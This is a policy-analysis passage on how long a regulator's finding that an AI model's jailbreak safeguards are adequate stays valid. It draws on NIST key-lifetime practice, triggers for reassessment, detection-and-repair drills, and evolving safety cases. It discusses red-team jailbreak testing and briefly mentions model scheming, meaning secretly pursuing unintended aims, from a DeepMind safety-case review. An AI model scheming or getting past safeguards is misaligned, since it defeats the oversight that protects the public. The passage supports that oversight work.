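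Cryptographers can make such forecasts because breaking a sound method means solving a specific mathematical problem. They can count the steps in the best known attack and estimate how fast computers will improve. They can also add a large safety margin. Going from 112 to 128 bits of security makes the attacker's work 65,536 times greater, and the main drawback for the user is somewhat slower processing. If the cost of computing halved every two years, those 16 extra bits would offset 32 years of that decline.

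Nobody has a comparable theory of jailbreaks. A regulator can measure how long particular testers took to get past a safeguard, but a more inventive tester might need a tenth of the time.

Forecasts can fail even in cryptography. NIST warns that quantum computers would significantly affect its estimates, and reports that the SHA-1 method has turned out to provide less than 80 bits of security in digital signatures. A key's strength also depends on how it was generated. NIST would normally rate 2,048-bit RSA keys at 112 bits, but those from the chips with the ROCA flaw were far easier to break.

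NIST has also revised its plans. A document from NAESB, a North American energy standards body, lists later dates for common types of digital signature. Users could keep 112-bit versions until 2035 if they accepted the risk after 2030. At that point they would also have to give up the 128-bit versions, which had no end date in the earlier guide, because quantum computers threaten both. NIST's draft revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) removes the dates and refers readers to a separate guide on moving to stronger methods.

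Agencies therefore can't rely on dates alone. NIST tells them to choose methods that should remain secure for a system's whole life, or to make sure those methods are easy to replace. It calls flexibility the most important approach.

### How long a finding would hold

A simple formula can illustrate how long a dated finding might last if attacks improved steadily. Suppose breaking a safeguard takes *E* hours on the day of approval, the reference adversary has *B* hours, and the effort needed halves every *H* months. After *t* months, the attack takes

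E × 2^(−t/H) hours

The finding stops being true when this figure falls to *B*. If that happens after *T* months, then

E × 2^(−T/H) = B, so T = H × log₂(E/B)

The logarithm is the number of times the effort can halve before the attacker has enough time to succeed. If the attacker has 100 hours and the effort halves every six months, the effort to break a 400-hour safeguard can halve twice, so the finding holds for 12 months. If the safeguard takes 110 hours to break, the finding holds for only about 25 days.

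| Effort at approval (attacker has 100 hours) | Halves every 3 months | Halves every 6 months | Halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 hours | 0.4 months | 0.8 months | 1.7 months |
| 200 hours | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 400 hours | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1,600 hours | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Both the 110-hour and the 400-hour safeguard would pass a test that stopped after 100 hours, so the regulator could not tell which one qualified for a year's approval. To justify a longer licence, testers have to keep attacking beyond the reference adversary's limit. If the effort needed to break a safeguard halves every six months, testers would have to fail for 400 hours to support a one-year licence, 1,600 hours for a two-year licence and about 105 million hours for a ten-year licence. In NIST's terms, the 400-hour safeguard has a margin of two bits.

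The halving times in the table are invented. The AI Security Institute's measurements of rising jailbreak effort can't be used to estimate a real one, because they compare different models with different safeguards. To measure it, a regulator could keep an unchanged copy of the approved system and have a new team of similar skill attack it every three months with the latest methods. If the effort fell from 400 hours to 280 between two tests, the halving time would be about six months. One pair of tests would give only a rough figure, since some teams are better or luckier than others.

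### When somebody publishes the attack

The formula fails if attacks improve suddenly. Suppose the 400-hour safeguard has been in use for two months. By the formula, breaking it should still take 317 hours. Then somebody publishes a technique that lets a similar attacker get through in two hours. At the steady rate, the effort would have taken nearly four years to fall that far. The finding is now false, even though it doesn't expire for another ten months.

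A regulator could treat such publications as random events. If one appears on average every 12 months, the chance that none appears within *T* months is e^(−T/12). A finding valid for 12 months would have a 37 per cent chance of reaching its expiry date without one, and a finding valid for three months would have a 78 per cent chance. Shorter licences limit how long a false finding can remain in force, but with three-month licences testers would have to repeat the evaluation four times a year, and a false finding could still stand for nearly three months.

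### Events that reopen a finding

The European smart-card scheme allows reassessment when the threat to a certified product changes, and an AI licence could do the same. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) suggests reassessing an AI safety case after model updates, jumps in capability, changes in how the developer uses the model, or new threat intelligence. A licence would have to state more precisely when each kind of event counts. For an attacker with 100 hours, the triggers might look like this:

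| Event | When it would reopen the finding | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A new jailbreak | Testers with the reference adversary's means can repeat it within 100 hours | Methods that attackers keep secret |
| A routine retest | The effort needed falls below 200 hours | Methods the testers don't know |
| A change to the product | The company adds tools, widens access or loosens its classifiers | A series of small changes that add up |
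| A change in attackers' tools | A cheap new program greatly speeds up known attacks | Gradual improvement |
| Misuse or theft | Somebody uses the model in a serious attack or copies its weights | Harm that has already happened |

The trigger for a routine retest is set at twice the attacker's limit to give early warning. If the effort needed to break the safeguards halves every six months, the regulator would have six months to act before they became too weak. The regulator would get no such warning of a published technique.

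Zhang would have auditors return only when a company changes the attacker profiles in its safety policy or releases a new frontier model. Zhang argues that this leaves no period in which the company's practice could drift from its policy. But a model could stay on sale for 18 months without a policy change or a new release, and attackers could keep improving during that time without prompting a new audit. A licence would need at least one trigger for a new audit that depends on what attackers can do.

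Triggers can also be too sensitive. Suppose outsiders report 600 possible jailbreaks a year, of which three are serious. A trigger that catches all three but also reacts to 2 per cent of the others would reopen the finding about 15 times a year, and only one reopening in five would be justified. If each review took 30 days, reviewers would have 450 days of work a year for one model. If the model also had to be suspended during each review, the company could hardly sell it. One suspension kept Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

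If every submission to a bounty programme put the licence at risk, companies would also have a reason to discourage reports, even though these help them find weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious safety evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

A regulator could reduce false alarms by giving testers a few days to reproduce each reported jailbreak, within the reference adversary's limits, before reopening the finding. If this cut false alarms from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the regulator would reopen the finding about four times a year, and three of those reopenings would be justified. The company could keep the model on sale during a review but restrict the affected use. As in the original licensing decision, it would have to show that its repaired safeguards met the standard.

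### Certifying detection and repair

The regulator could accept that attackers will sometimes get through, and certify that the company can notice and repair its safeguards in time. How quickly the company must act depends on how long an attacker needs access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit in their safety case arbitrary, and it would be useless if an attacker could get everything they needed from one conversation.

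The response time should include the time it takes to discover the attack. Suppose attackers find four separate jailbreaks a year and the company takes ten days to repair each one after noticing it. If it notices them at once, a working jailbreak exists on about 11 per cent of days. If it takes 20 days to notice each one, the share rises to about 33 per cent. A licence that limited only the repair time would treat these two cases alike.

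A regulator could test the whole response with unannounced drills. Using ordinary accounts, it could try a jailbreak the company doesn't know about and measure how long the company takes to detect it. If the company misses it, the regulator could hand over the details and time the repair.

Clymer and colleagues describe a way to get more evidence from each jailbreak, in which the developer edits it into several variants and gives each to a different tester. A regulator could use the variants to check whether the developer had fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked one wording. The drill should also record how many harmless requests the repaired system newly refuses, because a developer could meet any deadline by blocking nearly everything.

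The licence would still need to require a minimum level of resistance to the reference adversary, however quickly the company fixed jailbreaks. A company that fixed each one within a day would leave its model exposed almost continuously if a new one appeared every day.

The company should also look for people who used the jailbreak before the repair. NIST tells agencies to treat data as suspect once somebody has broken the encryption that protected it, since an attacker may have kept a copy. An AI company could likewise search its records for earlier uses of the same technique. It would have to keep the relevant records long enough, which would reduce its customers' privacy.

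None of this works for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor or repair copies that other people hold. The finding for an open-weight model is therefore permanent in practice, even if the licence has an expiry date. Some developers offer the same model through their own service and as a download, so a regulator should not count a successful drill on the service towards approval of the download.

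### Safety cases that change during operation

If the finding can change after approval, the safety case behind it has to change too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that aviation, rail and nuclear operators maintain their safety cases throughout a system's life. AI developers have adopted the term "safety case", but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that their safety cases for alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) differ significantly from established practice.

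The review examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm through *scheming* (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The argument covered "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this limit to any measurable ability. The reviewers pointed out that during that time the company would be working to improve some of the abilities that could invalidate the case, such as planning and a model's awareness of its situation, because they also make a model more useful. They warned that even a good safety case "degrades silently" without a way to maintain it.

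To keep a case valid, they recommend events that trigger reassessment, a process for feeding operating data back into the risk assessment, and explicit conditions under which the case no longer holds. Outside reviewers would also need to work quickly. This team of six spent about one day a week each on the review for three months, so a regulator working at that pace would finish shortly before a case valid for four months expired.

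*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests a more detailed design, in which developers link measurements, called *safety performance indicators*, to the claims in a safety case and set thresholds for alerts. They also record when they collected each piece of evidence, compare new versions of a system with old ones, and keep the ability to return to an earlier version.

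The indicator for a claim that safeguards withstand 100 hours of attack could be the time a fresh red team needs to break them. The design mainly addresses changes to the AI system, such as retraining or added tools. A case about misuse would also need to record which attack methods and tools the testers had, because new ones can make a result out of date even if the system stays the same.

Makers of automated vehicles face a similar problem. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), improvements to a vehicle's safety case should come mainly from evidence gathered in use, and a warning from an indicator should prompt an update before the risk becomes unreasonable. New laws, standards and safety mechanisms can also prompt an update. The method is harder to apply to jailbreaks because attackers try to make dangerous conversations look ordinary, whereas people usually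 notice a car crash. A low number of detected jailbreaks could mean strong safeguards or poor monitoring, and a regulator would need drills to tell which.

A company's policy may also allow for updates without requiring any. Stelling and colleagues quote a developer's policy under which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". They praise the commitment to monitoring but want more detail on what would make an update necessary. The policy as written lets the company decide this after seeing the evidence. A licence could set in advance the indicators and thresholds that would require an update.

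### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

All four forms assume that tests can support a finding of safety. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, disputed this on 2 February 2026 before the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. He said that existing tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (*Evidence*, 2026). He did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future.

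Krueger was talking about superintelligent AI, but Zhang applies his remark to tests for misuse. Zhang also quotes Anthropic's admission, about its Claude Opus 4.6 model, that clearly ruling out the next level of dangerous capability "may soon be difficult or impossible". The logic is sound for any claim that nobody can get past a safeguard, because however many attacks have failed, the next attacker could succeed and disprove the claim.

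Licences in other fields don't require that kind of proof. American nuclear plants must provide reasonable assurance that they can withstand a defined attacker, and a smart card can keep its certificate despite a known weakness if exploiting it takes enough effort. NIST expects an approved encryption method to provide "adequate protection" for a limited period. The claim in a safety case is only that a system is safe enough. Two other witnesses at the Canadian hearing, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, proposed approving AI products in a similar way to drugs. Tegmark wanted trials to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, which a drug can do despite having side effects.

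Tests can support a claim that protection is adequate, since enough failed attacks put an upper limit on a similar attacker's chance of success. Krueger's point still restricts what the regulator can conclude, because that limit does not apply to attackers with better methods. Drug trials have an advantage here, since patients don't study the results to find ways to make the drug fail.

The word "adequate" can also hide a low standard. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases create false confidence, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A regulator should therefore publish the chance of failure it will accept and explain why, even if it keeps the attacker's exact limits secret.

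The comparison with other licences is most convincing when a failure does limited harm and the company can repair it. It is much less convincing for the systems Krueger had in mind, since he fears that a small error in a superintelligent AI's goals could cause human extinction, which no later repair could undo. It is also less convincing for an open-weight model with dangerous abilities, because the developer can't undo the release if the approval was a mistake.
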